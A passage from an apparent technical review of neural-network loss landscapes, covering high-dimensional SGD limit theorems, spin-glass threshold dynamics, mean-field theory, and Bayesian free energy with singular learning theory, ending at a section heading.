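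Even the MNIST result may have a simpler explanation. All runs made the same number of passes through the data, so those with batches of 32 took 16 times as many steps as those with batches of 512. With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian shrinks as a network assigns higher probability to the right answers, so the trace may be low just because training had progressed further. In one run with batches of 32, the trace fell from 30.8 after five passes to 0.4 after 20, while accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.5%.

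The Fisher-based measure gave nearly the same results. Ahmed and colleagues had to estimate it from only the diagonal of G, so it is only approximately invariant to rescaling. On MNIST, it was about 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, so both measures ranked the solutions in the same order. On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the measure from about 386,000 to 95,000, but accuracy also fell, from 80.7% to 60.9%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and conclude that the measure is informative only for runs that have converged.

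García Malaxechebarría and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, also caution that sharpness is closely tied to settings such as the learning rate and does not necessarily track generalization across setups. The experiments in earlier sections also give limited support for flatness as a predictor of generalization. Yang and colleagues found flatter solutions at higher noise but almost the same average test accuracy, and Juneja and colleagues could predict a language model's strategy much better from its cluster than from its sharpness.

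Better evidence that flatness helps generalization comes from training methods designed to find flat solutions. Sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights instead of the loss at those weights. Ahmed and colleagues report that this method and its variants have consistently improved generalization across architectures. However, the method changes every step of training, so its networks may differ from ordinarily trained ones in more than their flatness.

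## SGD on fresh high-dimensional data, where chance at the start decides the outcome

With millions of parameters, one can rarely tell which basin a starting point lies in just by looking at it, as one can with one or two. For some problems, though, it is enough to follow a few summary statistics, such as the length of the weight vector or its overlap with the true signal. In *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) proved conditions under which a few such statistics describe a whole run of SGD that draws one new example at every step. In this section, L(θ) therefore means the average loss over all possible data, not the loss on a fixed training set.

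### From many parameters to a few numbers

Let u(θ) be a summary statistic and V the covariance of the gradient noise for a single example. Expanding u to second order gives its average change in one step. Dividing by η, so that one unit of time again equals 1/η steps, and dropping a term that vanishes for small η leaves

−∇L · ∇u + (η/2) · tr(V∇²u)

The first term is the change under gradient flow on the average loss, and the second is a correction due to noise. The correction is zero for an overlap, because an overlap is linear in the weights and random pushes in opposite directions cancel on average. For the squared length ‖θ‖², it equals η · tr V, because random pushes lengthen a vector on average and the contributions from perpendicular directions add up. If the noise has variance 1 in each of d directions, the correction is ηd.

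The critical learning rate therefore scales as η = c/d for some constant c. When η is much smaller than 1/d, the correction disappears and the statistics follow gradient flow. At η = c/d, the correction remains even as d grows. One unit of time then takes d/c steps, so the number of examples a run needs grows in proportion to the dimension.

The statistics also fluctuate, with a variance per unit of time of η · ∇uᵀV∇u. The theorem requires bounds on the gradients and the noise, and it requires that, for large d, the average change and the fluctuations depend only on the summary statistics. Under these conditions, the statistics follow a differential equation in a few variables. In all of the paper's examples, the fluctuations of the natural statistics vanish as d grows, so the path becomes deterministic even though each step is noisy.

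The exception is near a fixed point, where the average change is zero and the remaining fluctuations, of order 1/√d, determine what happens next. Random starts often lie near such a point. Magnifying the statistics by √d around the fixed point gives an SDE for this stage.

### A start with almost no signal

In the spiked matrix model, each example is a d × d matrix

Y = s·vvᵀ + W

where v is an unknown direction of length 1, s is the strength of the signal, and W is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every entry. SGD adjusts a vector x so that xxᵀ comes close to Y in squared error. Two statistics are enough: the overlap m = x·v and the squared length q of the rest of x. With η = c/d, they follow

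dm/dt = 4m(s − m² − q)

dq/dt = −8(m² + q)(q − c)

Under gradient flow, c is zero, so q shrinks to zero and any start with a nonzero overlap ends exactly in the direction of v or −v. At the critical scaling, noise keeps q at c. The overlap settles at √(s − c) or −√(s − c) if s is greater than c, and at zero otherwise. The learning rate therefore sets a threshold for s below which SGD fails to recover the direction of v, although gradient flow on the same average loss would succeed.

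A random start with length 1 has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.001 in a million dimensions. As d grows, this tends to the fixed point m = 0. For c = 1, the magnified overlap M = √d · m follows

dM = 4(s − 1)M dt + 2√2 dB

where B is Brownian motion. If s is less than 1, the drift pulls M back toward zero. If s is greater than 1, M grows exponentially and reaches the size of √d after about d · ln d/(8(s − 1)) steps. For s = 2 and a million dimensions, that is about 1.7 million steps. Ben Arous and colleagues expect a time of order d · log d but don't prove it.

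The equation also shows how chance decides between v and −v. The outcome depends on the sign of the starting value of M, which has variance 1, plus a contribution from early noise, which has variance 1/(s − 1). At s = 2 the two variances are equal, and a run has a 3/4 probability of ending on the side where it began. The choice doesn't matter here because v and −v give the same matrix.

With three-way arrays (tensors) instead of matrices, a random start usually fails. For c = 1, the overlap then follows

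dm/dt = 6m(sm − (1 + m²)²)

At s = 4 this has a stable solution at m = 1, but a run reaches it only if its overlap starts above 0.296. A random start in a million dimensions has an overlap of about 0.001, so the overlap falls toward zero. For the overlap to grow from such a start, s must be of order √d.

### Two clusters and two hidden units

The same method applies to small neural networks. Suppose the data form two clusters in d dimensions, one centered at μ with label 1 and one centered at −μ with label 0. The network has two ReLU units and outputs the probability of label 1:

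σ(v₁ · ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂·x)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the squared weights. The task is easy, since the sign of μ·x gives the best possible answer. Seven statistics describe a run: the output weights v₁ and v₂, the overlaps of w₁ and w₂ with μ, and the lengths and inner product of the parts of w₁ and w₂ perpendicular to μ.

If the clusters are tight, the starting signs of v₁ and v₂ determine the result, because neither output weight changes sign during training. A unit with a positive output weight raises the predicted probability of label 1, so training turns it toward μ. A unit with a negative output weight turns toward −μ. If the signs differ, the units turn toward different clusters and the network becomes an optimal classifier. If the signs agree, both units turn toward the same cluster. Neither then responds to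 the other cluster, so the network gives every example there a probability of 1/2.

Random signs agree half of the time, so SGD first reaches a poor classifier with probability 1/2. Such a run still lowers the loss. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared weights, the total loss is 0.693 at zero weights, 0.597 at the poor classifier and 0.500 at the good one. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated the problem in 500 dimensions for 50,000 steps, and the share of runs that reached a good classifier matched the predicted half.

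### Four clusters in an XOR arrangement

XOR ("exclusive or") is a classification problem that no straight boundary can solve. In its cluster version, the clusters centered at μ and −μ have label 1, and those centered at ν and −ν, on a perpendicular line, have label 0. A network with four ReLU units can classify the data optimally if each unit responds to a different cluster.

Two signs at initialization determine which cluster a unit takes. If its output weight starts positive, it can only turn toward μ or −μ, depending on the sign of its small starting overlap with μ. If its output weight starts negative, it can only turn toward ν or −ν, depending on the sign of its overlap with ν. Each unit is therefore equally likely to take any of the four clusters.

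Four units can be assigned to the four clusters in 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways, and 4! = 24 of these cover every cluster. The probability of success is therefore 24/256 = 3/32, or about 9%. In the other 29/32 of cases, SGD first reaches a poor classifier. Ben Arous and colleagues get the same result by multiplying the probability that exactly two output weights are positive, 3/8, by the probability that both pairs of units split between their two clusters, 1/2 × 1/2. Their simulations in 500 dimensions matched this prediction.

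Most failures are partial. The network misses exactly one cluster in 56% of runs, two in 33% and three in fewer than 2%. As before, it gives examples from a missed cluster a probability of 1/2.

Extra units improve the odds because each one is another chance to cover a missing cluster, and several units can share a cluster without harm. With K units, the probability of covering all four is

1 − 4·(3/4)^K + 6·(1/2)^K − 4·(1/4)^K

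| Hidden units | Probability of reaching an optimal classifier |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 23.4% |
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 12 | 87.5% |
| 16 | 96.0% |
| 20 | 98.7% |

In wide networks, each additional unit lowers the probability of failure by about a quarter. Ben Arous and colleagues present this as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks succeed because they are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with good starting weights.

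Width also changes whether the optimal solutions are connected. With four units, the 24 optimal solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the units. With more than four, the spare units connect them into a single set, as the third unit did in the earlier |x| example.

### Why more noise doesn't fix a bad start

In the limit of tight clusters, the noise correction disappears from the equations of both classification problems, so the odds are the same for every value of c. A higher learning rate within the critical scaling doesn't make a good classifier more likely. (If the clusters are wider, early sampling noise can help to decide the sign of a tiny overlap, as it does in the spiked matrix model.)

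The poor classifiers are not local minima behind a barrier either. In the two-cluster problem with positive output weights, they form a quarter circle

v₁² + v₂² = constant

along which the loss doesn't change. At each end of the arc, one unit has zero weight, and the loss falls if that unit's output weight becomes negative. The poor classifiers are therefore saddles, and Kramers' formula doesn't apply to them.

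To leave, a run must shrink one unit to zero and let it grow again with the opposite sign. In the tight-cluster limit, the noise acting on a unit is proportional to the unit's own weight, so it fades as the weight approaches zero and never brings the weight all the way there. Ben Arous and colleagues conclude that the crossing is impossible in this limit. They state that with wider clusters it happens only on a much longer timescale than reaching the poor classifier, but they don't estimate how long it takes.

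If escape takes this long, it is more practical to detect a failed run and start again. With four units, success would take about 11 random starts on average. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that could be used to detect failure: when an XOR run reaches a poor classifier, the output-layer part of the Hessian develops fewer than four outlier eigenvalues. In the paper's plots, the number of outliers equals the number of clusters the network can distinguish. This test requires knowing how many clusters to expect, which is rarely known for real data.

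### Starts that only delay learning

A bad start can also slow training without changing the solution it reaches. Physicists pioneered the use of summary statistics for SGD in the 1990s, according to *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026). Saad and Solla (1995) used them to study a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The student's error falls, stays almost constant for a long time and then falls again.

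*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) summarizes an earlier explanation of the plateau. On the plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. This state is an unstable fixed point. Small differences in the starting overlaps grow exponentially until the student leaves the plateau and each unit can specialize. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) found that the length of the plateau is proportional to the number of student units and also depends on the variance of the starting overlaps.

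More units help in the XOR problem, but they can increase the final error in other tasks. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) studied students with more units than their teacher. With sigmoidal units and fixed output weights, the student's final error on new data rose linearly with the number of surplus units, all else equal.

### Reused data, other distributions and larger networks

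The results above require a new example at every step, but most image networks see each training example many times. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) extended the theory to a fixed dataset whose size grows in proportion to the dimension. Its model predicts labels that depend on a few directions in the data.

At the critical learning rate, SGD selects each example only a few times per pass, and each selection makes the model's prediction for that example jump at a random time. Brownian motion doesn't reproduce these jumps, so outside linear regression the standard SDE has a different limit from real SGD. Fan and Wang's simulations show that SGD can reach local minima that generalize differently from those reached by gradient flow or the SDE. Their equations predict these differences, which are deterministic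 rather than due to chance in a particular run. If the dataset is much larger than the dimension, their equations reduce to the earlier ones for fresh data.

The proofs for the cluster problems also rely on Gaussian data. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, proved that SGD follows the same deterministic paths for other distributions with matching means and variances. The noise must be independent across coordinates, and the starting weights and cluster centers must be spread over many coordinates. The theorem assumes a loss with three derivatives, so as stated it doesn't cover ReLU networks. The fluctuations near fixed points, however, depend on finer details of the distribution, which makes escape from a poor classifier harder to predict than the chance of reaching one.

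In the cluster problems, the number of hidden units stays fixed as the dimension grows, so the number of statistics stays small. The XOR network needs 22 statistics with four units and 270 with 20. If the width grows with the dimension, the table of overlaps becomes a large matrix. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* develops a theory for that case. The average loss in the XOR problem is also simple. With four units it has only 39 connected sets of critical points, whereas other high-dimensional landscapes have exponentially many minima.

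## Gradient descent on rough landscapes with exponentially many minima

In a rough landscape, the number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of parameters N, which makes them too numerous to list. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, calls such landscapes rugged and expects the search for the global minimum to be slow because it gets trapped in local minima. Theorists study these landscapes by making the loss a random function and looking for properties that hold for almost every draw. The standard models come from the physics of spin glasses. These are magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, so no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair.

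### A random loss on a sphere

The pure spherical model with three-way interactions has the loss

H(x) = (1/N) · Σ Jᵢⱼₖ xᵢxⱼxₖ

where the sum runs over all triples of parameters. The coefficients J are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They stay fixed during the run, like a training set. The parameters x stay on a sphere of radius √N, and descent follows the slope along its surface. Let e = H/N be the loss per parameter. It is close to zero at a random point and can be negative.

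The Kac-Rice method counts the critical points of such a function. For a function f of one variable, the count is

∫ δ(f′(x)) · |f″(x)| dx

where δ is an infinitely narrow spike with area 1 at zero. Each critical point contributes 1/|f″| from the spike, times |f″|, which makes 1. For the running example the integral is therefore 3. With N parameters, the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant takes the place of |f″|.

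Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, explain how to average this count over the random coefficients. All points on the sphere are statistically alike, so it is enough to study one point and multiply by the area of the sphere. At a point with loss e per parameter, the Hessian is a random symmetric matrix plus −3e times the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of the random part fill a semicircle between −4.90 and 4.90. A lower loss therefore shifts all the curvatures upward together:

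| Loss per parameter | Lowest curvature | Directions that curve downward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.90 | 50% |
| −1 | −1.90 | 14% |
| −1.5 | −0.40 | 1.4% |
| −1.633 | 0 | none |
| −1.657 | 0.07 | none |

The last row gives the lowest loss in the landscape, which *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* (Sagun, Güney and colleagues, 2014) calculates from earlier theorems.

Almost all critical points above −1.633 are saddles, and almost all below it are minima. For a critical point at −1 to be a minimum, 14% of its Hessian eigenvalues would have to change from negative to positive. The probability of this falls exponentially in N², while the number of critical points grows only exponentially in N, so there are practically no such minima. Below −1.633, the probability that a single eigenvalue is negative falls exponentially in N, so saddles with a few downward directions exist there, but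 minima vastly outnumber them.

For this model, the formula gives about exp(0.0132·N) minima, most of them close to −1.633. With 10,000 parameters, that is roughly 10⁵⁷. This is an average over landscapes, but mathematicians have proved that in the pure model a typical landscape has about the average number, so the average there doesn't come mostly from a few unusual landscapes.

### The level where descent stalls

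The value −1.633 is called the threshold, and descent from a random start stalls there. Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993), in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, derived this for descent with a little noise. They let N go to infinity before looking at long times, so their result covers long runs but not runs whose length grows with N.

The run doesn't settle in one minimum. Near the threshold many directions are almost flat, and the run keeps drifting along them, more and more slowly. Cugliandolo and Kurchan found that the overlap between its positions at a late time t′ and a much later time t is proportional to

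(t′/t)^ν

for some ν between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two times matters. A run of age 1,000 therefore needs ten times as long to move a given distance as it did at age 100. Physicists call this slowdown aging. The overlap with the starting point tends to zero, so the run eventually forgets where it began.

Barriers between the minima below the threshold grow in proportion to N, so by the escape formulas in earlier sections, crossing them takes a time exponential in N. But the stalled run has covered 98.6% of the distance from zero to the lowest possible loss, so in this model getting stuck raises the final loss only slightly.

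Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics for Pure Spherical Spin Glasses*, proved the prediction for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added Brownian motion. At a low enough temperature, the run gets arbitrarily close to the threshold within a time that doesn't depend on N. With overwhelming probability, it then stays near or below the threshold for a time exponential in N, even if the starting point was chosen with full knowledge of the landscape. If the starting point was chosen without that knowledge, the run can't get noticeably below the threshold in any fixed time. The proof of this last result uses a limit on all algorithms whose output changes only moderately when the coefficients change slightly, so the obstacle isn't specific to gradient descent.

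The theorem does not cover noiseless descent, because a low-temperature run of length t corresponds to gradient flow for a time equal to t divided by the temperature. That time grows without limit as the temperature goes to zero.

Simulations agree with the theory once N is large. Sagun and colleagues ran gradient descent 5,000 times at each of several values of N. In small systems the runs stopped at widely scattered losses, but in large ones they all stopped in a narrow band just above −1.633. A stochastic version, which split the loss into a sum of independent random parts and used one part per step, reached the same level, so sampling noise gave no advantage here.

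### Mixed models, where the start matters

In the pure model, every term multiplies three parameters, so the loss alone determines how far the Hessian's spectrum shifts. In a mixed model with both three-way and four-way terms, the shift is minus three times the three-way part of the loss, minus four times the four-way part, so two critical points with the same loss can have quite different curvatures.

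Physicists call a minimum marginal when its spectrum just touches zero. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, studied a mixed model where this happens when the shift is 6. The same shift can occur at different total losses. Parts of −0.762 and −0.929 give it at a total loss of −1.691, and parts of −0.80 and −0.90 give it at −1.70. A Kac-Rice calculation for this model gives marginal minima at every loss between about −1.72 and −1.64, whereas in the pure model they exist only at the threshold.

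Folena and colleagues let the system settle at a chosen temperature, then ran gradient descent without noise from there. From random starts and from temperatures above about 1, the loss approached −1.6905, the threshold for this model. From cooler starts, the loss fell below the threshold and the run kept some memory of its starting point. An approximate theory puts the change at a temperature of 0.91. The system still reaches equilibrium in a reasonable time down to 0.805, so starts somewhat cooler than 0.91 can be prepared.

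These results are extrapolated to infinite time from numerical solutions that run to a time of 2,500, and there is still no exact theory of the final state. Folena and colleagues do not settle whether the memory sets in at a sharp transition. *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020) describes three regimes that depend on the starting temperature in simulations of finite systems. It also notes that in the pure model even arbitrarily slow cooling ends at the same threshold, so annealing helps only in the mixed model.

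In Folena and colleagues' model, descent from a random start ends at a loss of −1.6905. Sellke's formula for the lowest loss that stable algorithms can reach in a mixed model gives −1.6995 for this model, so preparing the start with an ordinary cooling run of fixed length lowers the final loss by less than 0.01. Marginal minima are most numerous at a loss of about −1.68, above where descent from a random start ends, so the loss of the most numerous minima is not a reliable guide to where a run will stop.

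### One typical parameter with a memory

Both sets of results rely on dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the N coupled equations of gradient descent with the equation for one typical parameter. Bonnaire and colleagues derive it for a perceptron, a model that predicts from one weighted sum of its inputs. They set the number of training examples to a fixed multiple of N.

The derivation singles out one weight w and asks how the others affect it. Each example pushes w a little, and with many examples these pushes add up to a force F(t) that is Gaussian. The weight w also slightly changes the model's errors, the other weights respond to this, and their response later acts back on w. This produces a memory term. The result is

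dw/dt = −k(t)·w(t) − ∫ R(t,t′)·w(t′) dt′ + F(t)

where the integral runs over all earlier times t′, and k(t) combines the average curvature of the loss with the constraint that keeps the weights on the sphere.

The function R and the covariance of F are unknown at first, but both are averages over the same process, so one can guess them, simulate many copies of the typical weight, compute the averages and repeat until they stop changing. The force is random even if the original descent has no noise, because it represents all the other weights, whose exact values the theory doesn't track.

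The solution gives the loss, the overlap with a true signal and the correlation between any two times. Mathematicians have proved the equations for several models, including the spherical spin glasses. It is much harder to prove what the equations imply at long times. According to Sellke, rigorous long-time analysis has succeeded only at high temperature or when the loss has only two-way terms. The theory also takes N to infinity at a fixed time, so it can't describe processes whose duration grows with N, such as crossing a high barrier.

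### How a signal makes bad minima unstable

In the models so far, all minima are equally meaningless. Learning problems also contain a signal, which gradient descent may or may not find before it gets trapped.

Suppose we want to recover a direction v in N dimensions from two noisy measurements, a matrix built from products vᵢvⱼ and a three-way tensor built from products vᵢvⱼvₖ. Let s and u be the inverse noise variances of the matrix and the tensor, respectively. The loss measures how poorly a candidate x fits both measurements. As before, a random start has almost no overlap with v, and at zero overlap the loss has exponentially many minima unrelated to v.

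Bonnaire and colleagues explain why gradient descent can still succeed. Without the signal, it reaches threshold points, where the lowest curvature is zero. The signal adds one term to the Hessian, which lowers the curvature along v by s. The tensor's signal has no effect there because its contribution depends on the cube of the overlap.

The noise in the Hessian can hide this term. Its eigenvalues fill a semicircle with radius 2r, where

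r = √(s + 2u)

A single added term of size s produces a separate eigenvalue only if s is greater than r. This is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. At the threshold, the separate eigenvalue equals

−(s − r)²/s

which is always negative. The threshold points then have a downhill direction that is partly aligned with v, and the run follows it to the signal.

For u = 1, the condition s > r becomes s² > s + 2, so descent should succeed when s is above 2. At s = 3, the separate eigenvalue is −0.19. At s = 1.5, there is no separate eigenvalue. Bonnaire and colleagues present a solution of the mean-field equations for this case in which the run ages without finding the signal.

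Many bad minima still exist just above s = 2. They lie at a lower loss than the threshold points, so their curvatures are shifted further upward and the separate eigenvalue stays positive. A run from a random start doesn't get to them because it reaches the unstable threshold points first. The bad minima disappear only at a much higher s, so counting them would give too pessimistic a prediction.

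Approximate message passing, an algorithm that uses the statistics of the noise, does better than gradient descent on this problem, succeeding from s = 1. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, lists this disadvantage of gradient-based methods as a main result for standard problems of this kind. The formula also implies that a more precise tensor makes descent harder. Increasing u from 1 to 4 raises the threshold for s from 2 to about 3.4, because the loss then gives more weight to a term that roughens the landscape but does not guide descent at zero overlap.

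This picture combines Kac-Rice counts with numerical solutions of the mean-field equations, and is not a complete proof. The time needed grows with N. Bonnaire and colleagues calculate it for the matrix alone, where the landscape has only 2N critical points. The run first approaches a plateau as if there were no signal, and leaves it after a time proportional to ln N.

### Phase retrieval and the changing Hessian

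Phase retrieval is closer to a neural network. The task is to recover a vector w from the squares of many random weighted sums of its entries, as in imaging methods that record the brightness of light but not its phase. The squares hide the sign of each sum, which makes the loss non-convex. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found the same mechanism in this problem in 2020. With few measurements per unknown, gradient flow stays at bad minima with large basins. Above a critical ratio of measurements to unknowns, these minima develop a downward direction toward w.

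In the matrix-tensor model, the condition s > r doesn't depend on the loss as long as the overlap is zero. In phase retrieval, by contrast, the noise in the Hessian changes during descent, and Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota tracked this change in 2024. With enough data, the Hessian at a random start already has a downward direction toward the signal, but this direction can disappear during descent, after which the run is trapped.

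Whether a run gets close to the signal before the early window ends depends on N, the number of unknowns. Suppose the overlap grows 100-fold during the window. For 10,000 unknowns, a random start has an overlap of about 0.01, so the run gets close to the signal. For 10 billion, the overlap grows only from 0.00001 to 0.001. Consistent with this, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota found that finite systems recover the signal with much less data than the theory for infinite N requires. That theory can therefore overestimate the data needed even for large systems, and the first steps of training can matter more than the minima at the end.

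Sampling noise can help in phase retrieval. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021) found settings in which stochastic versions of gradient descent recovered the signal perfectly while full-batch descent didn't. In the pure spin glass, however, stochastic and full-batch descent stopped at the same level, and in the tensor problem in the previous section, fresh noise pulls the overlap back toward zero. The effect of noise on a rough landscape therefore depends on what the landscape looks like in the directions that noise lets the algorithm explore.

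### Rare clusters of solutions

Counting can also mislead when a problem has many perfect solutions. In the binary perceptron problem, each weight is either 1 or −1, and the weights must classify a set of random patterns correctly. Calculations show that typical solutions are isolated, meaning that moving from one to another requires flipping a fixed fraction of all the weights at once. Some simple algorithms find solutions to large instances even though this isolation suggests that local search should fail.

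Baldassi and colleagues offered an explanation in 2015. Besides the isolated solutions, there are dense clusters in which a solution has exponentially many others within a short distance. The usual calculation misses these clusters because they contain such a small share of all solutions. To find them, the researchers weighted each solution according to how many others lie nearby, and they showed that the solutions found by algorithms have many neighbors.

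Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ isolated solutions and one cluster of 2⁵⁰. A solution picked at random lies in the cluster with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. But a search that changes a few weights at a time can reach the cluster from many sides, which it can't do with an isolated solution, and then keep moving between solutions inside the cluster. Baldassi and colleagues also linked the dense clusters to better generalization, which resembles the argument for flat minima. However, the weights here are discrete, so gradient descent doesn't apply directly.

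### How closely real networks resemble these models

Choromanska and colleagues argued in 2014 that the loss of a deep ReLU network behaves like the energy of a spherical spin glass in which each term has one factor per layer of weights. Nearly all low-lying minima would then have losses in a narrow band above the global minimum, which would explain why different training runs reach similar losses.

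The derivation needs strong assumptions. It assumes that whether a path from input to output is active does not depend on the input, although the input determines whether each ReLU unit is on. It also assumes that the inputs on different paths are independent, although many paths start from the same pixel. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous posed removing such assumptions as an open problem in 2015. Sagun and colleagues, who include LeCun and Ben Arous, say they do not claim that spin glasses and deep networks are directly equivalent.

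Sagun and colleagues looked for a similar floor in networks trained on MNIST. They trained a teacher network on half of the images, used its output probabilities as labels for the other half, and trained student networks on these. A student at least as large as the teacher can copy it exactly, so they took a training cost of zero to be possible. The students instead levelled off at similar costs, from 0.0183 for the smallest to 0.0168 for the largest.

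This is weak evidence that bad minima kept the loss from going lower. If the students minimized cross-entropy, as the teacher did, even an exact copy of the teacher would have a positive loss, because the teacher's labels are uncertain. In that case, the students may have come close to the lowest possible loss.

On the full MNIST training set, full-batch gradient descent and SGD reached almost the same training cost. For the larger of two networks, it was 0.000155 with full-batch descent and 0.000138 with SGD. But the SGD networks made fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images, averaging 174 compared with 194. SGD's noise may have influenced which good solution the network reached, even though it wasn't needed to avoid bad minima.

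The clearest test of the analogy with spin glasses is whether networks age, meaning that they move more slowly the longer they have trained. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), as summarized by Bonnaire and colleagues, measured how far a network's weights move in a given time, starting from different points in training. A network too small for its data aged like a spin glass and stopped at a positive training loss. A network with more parameters than it needed reached zero loss, and its later movement no longer depended on its age once they corrected for the strength of the noise. That later movement looks like diffusion along a connected valley.

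Comparing the number of parameters with the number of constraints helps explain the difference. A three-way spin glass with 1,000 parameters has a billion random coefficients, which no setting of the parameters can all satisfy, whereas an overparameterized network can satisfy all its training examples. Threshold levels and aging are therefore better models for networks that can't fit their data than for those that can.

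Urbani raises a more general doubt about both methods in this section. Engineers almost never use plain gradient descent, so even an exact solution of its dynamics would not explain why different algorithms reach similar results. Counting minima doesn't explain this either, because it is hard to say which of the exponentially many minima are relevant to a given algorithm.

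## How the Bayesian posterior weighs basins, and why SGD need not agree

Bayesian inference can compare basins without counting minima or following a training run. It assigns each basin a probability that depends on how well the basin's parameters fit the data and how much prior probability they have. If SGD ended in each basin with that probability, one could predict the result of training from the landscape alone.

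### Fit times volume

Let n be the number of training examples and L(θ) the average negative log-probability per example. The posterior probability of a basin is proportional to the integral of prior(θ) · exp(−nL(θ)) over the basin. Suppose the basin has a single minimum a, with d parameters and a Hessian H that has no zero eigenvalues. For large n, nearly all of the integral comes from the neighborhood of a, where the loss is close to quadratic, so

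weight ≈ exp(−nL(a)) · prior(a) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H)

The first factor measures fit. The rest is roughly the share of the prior probability on parameters that fit about as well as *a*. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain that weighting minima by this share applies Occam's razor, because the share is larger for minima whose parameters don't need fine-tuning.

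If the prior has standard deviation 1 and the minimum a is near the prior's center, each direction with curvature h multiplies the basin's posterior weight by 1/√(nh), where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a curvature of 1, this factor is 1%. Quadrupling the curvature in ten directions halves the factor for each, which lowers the basin's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A loss lower by 0.0007 per example would offset this.

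Smith and Le tested whether this kind of weight is related to generalization. They trained a linear classifier with 785 parameters on 800 images of the digits 0 and 1, once with correct labels and once with random labels. With a weak enough penalty on large parameters, the classifier fitted both sets of labels. They then used the formula to compare the classifier with a model that gives every label a probability of 1/2. With random labels, the comparison always favored the 50/50 model. With correct labels, it favored the classifier over a range of penalties, most strongly at the penalty that gave the lowest cross-entropy on test images.

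### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the formula divides by zero. Researchers call such a minimum degenerate, and the minima of overparameterized networks are highly degenerate. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to handle these cases. Its starting point is V(ε), the prior volume of the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as

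ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more near-optimal parameters remain as the tolerance becomes stricter. For the loss x², the near-optimal parameters form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For x⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Width for x² | Width for x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

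In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explains that if the loss near a point looks like a sum of k squares, λ is k/2, however many other parameters there are. A valley with 100 steep directions and a million flat ones therefore has λ = 50.

The posterior weight follows from V(ε). Parameters with an excess loss of ε carry a factor of exp(−nε), so only those with an excess of about 1/n or less contribute much. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The weight of the basin is then roughly exp(−nL₀) · n^(−λ), where L₀ is its lowest loss. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

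F ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n

The basin with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Watanabe proved the formula for a broad class of models, where its remaining terms grow more slowly than ln n. For an ordinary quadratic minimum, λ is d/2, which agrees with the Gaussian formula. The curvatures affect only the constant term, so for large n the number of steep directions matters more than how steep they are.

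For two minima of equal depth, one shaped like x⁴ and the other like x², the posterior odds in favor of the x⁴ minimum are about 10 to 1 with 10,000 examples and 100 to 1 with 100 million.

### How more data can move the posterior to another basin

Suppose basin A has a loss 0.001 lower than basin B, but λ is 10 in A and only 5 in B. If the other terms are equal, A's free energy minus B's is

−0.001n + 5 ln n

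This difference reaches zero at about 54,500 examples. Below that number B has more posterior probability, and above it A does.

| Examples | Posterior odds |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for B |
| 50,000 | 60 to 1 for B |
| 54,500 | About even |
| 60,000 | 150 to 1 for A |

The number is approximate even if both coefficients are exact, because the formula uses the average loss over all possible data, while the posterior depends on the examples actually drawn. If the difference between the two solutions' losses on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.05 across examples, random variation in the sample typically moves the switch by about 13,000 examples.

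A training run doesn't automatically follow this switch. Suppose a run is already in B when the dataset reaches 54,500 examples, and the barrier to A is 0.01 high. At the posterior's temperature of 1/n, the exponent in Kramers' formula is 545. The leading factor in the escape time is then about 10²³⁷, so even an algorithm designed to sample the posterior would stay in B.

### When SGD would sample the posterior

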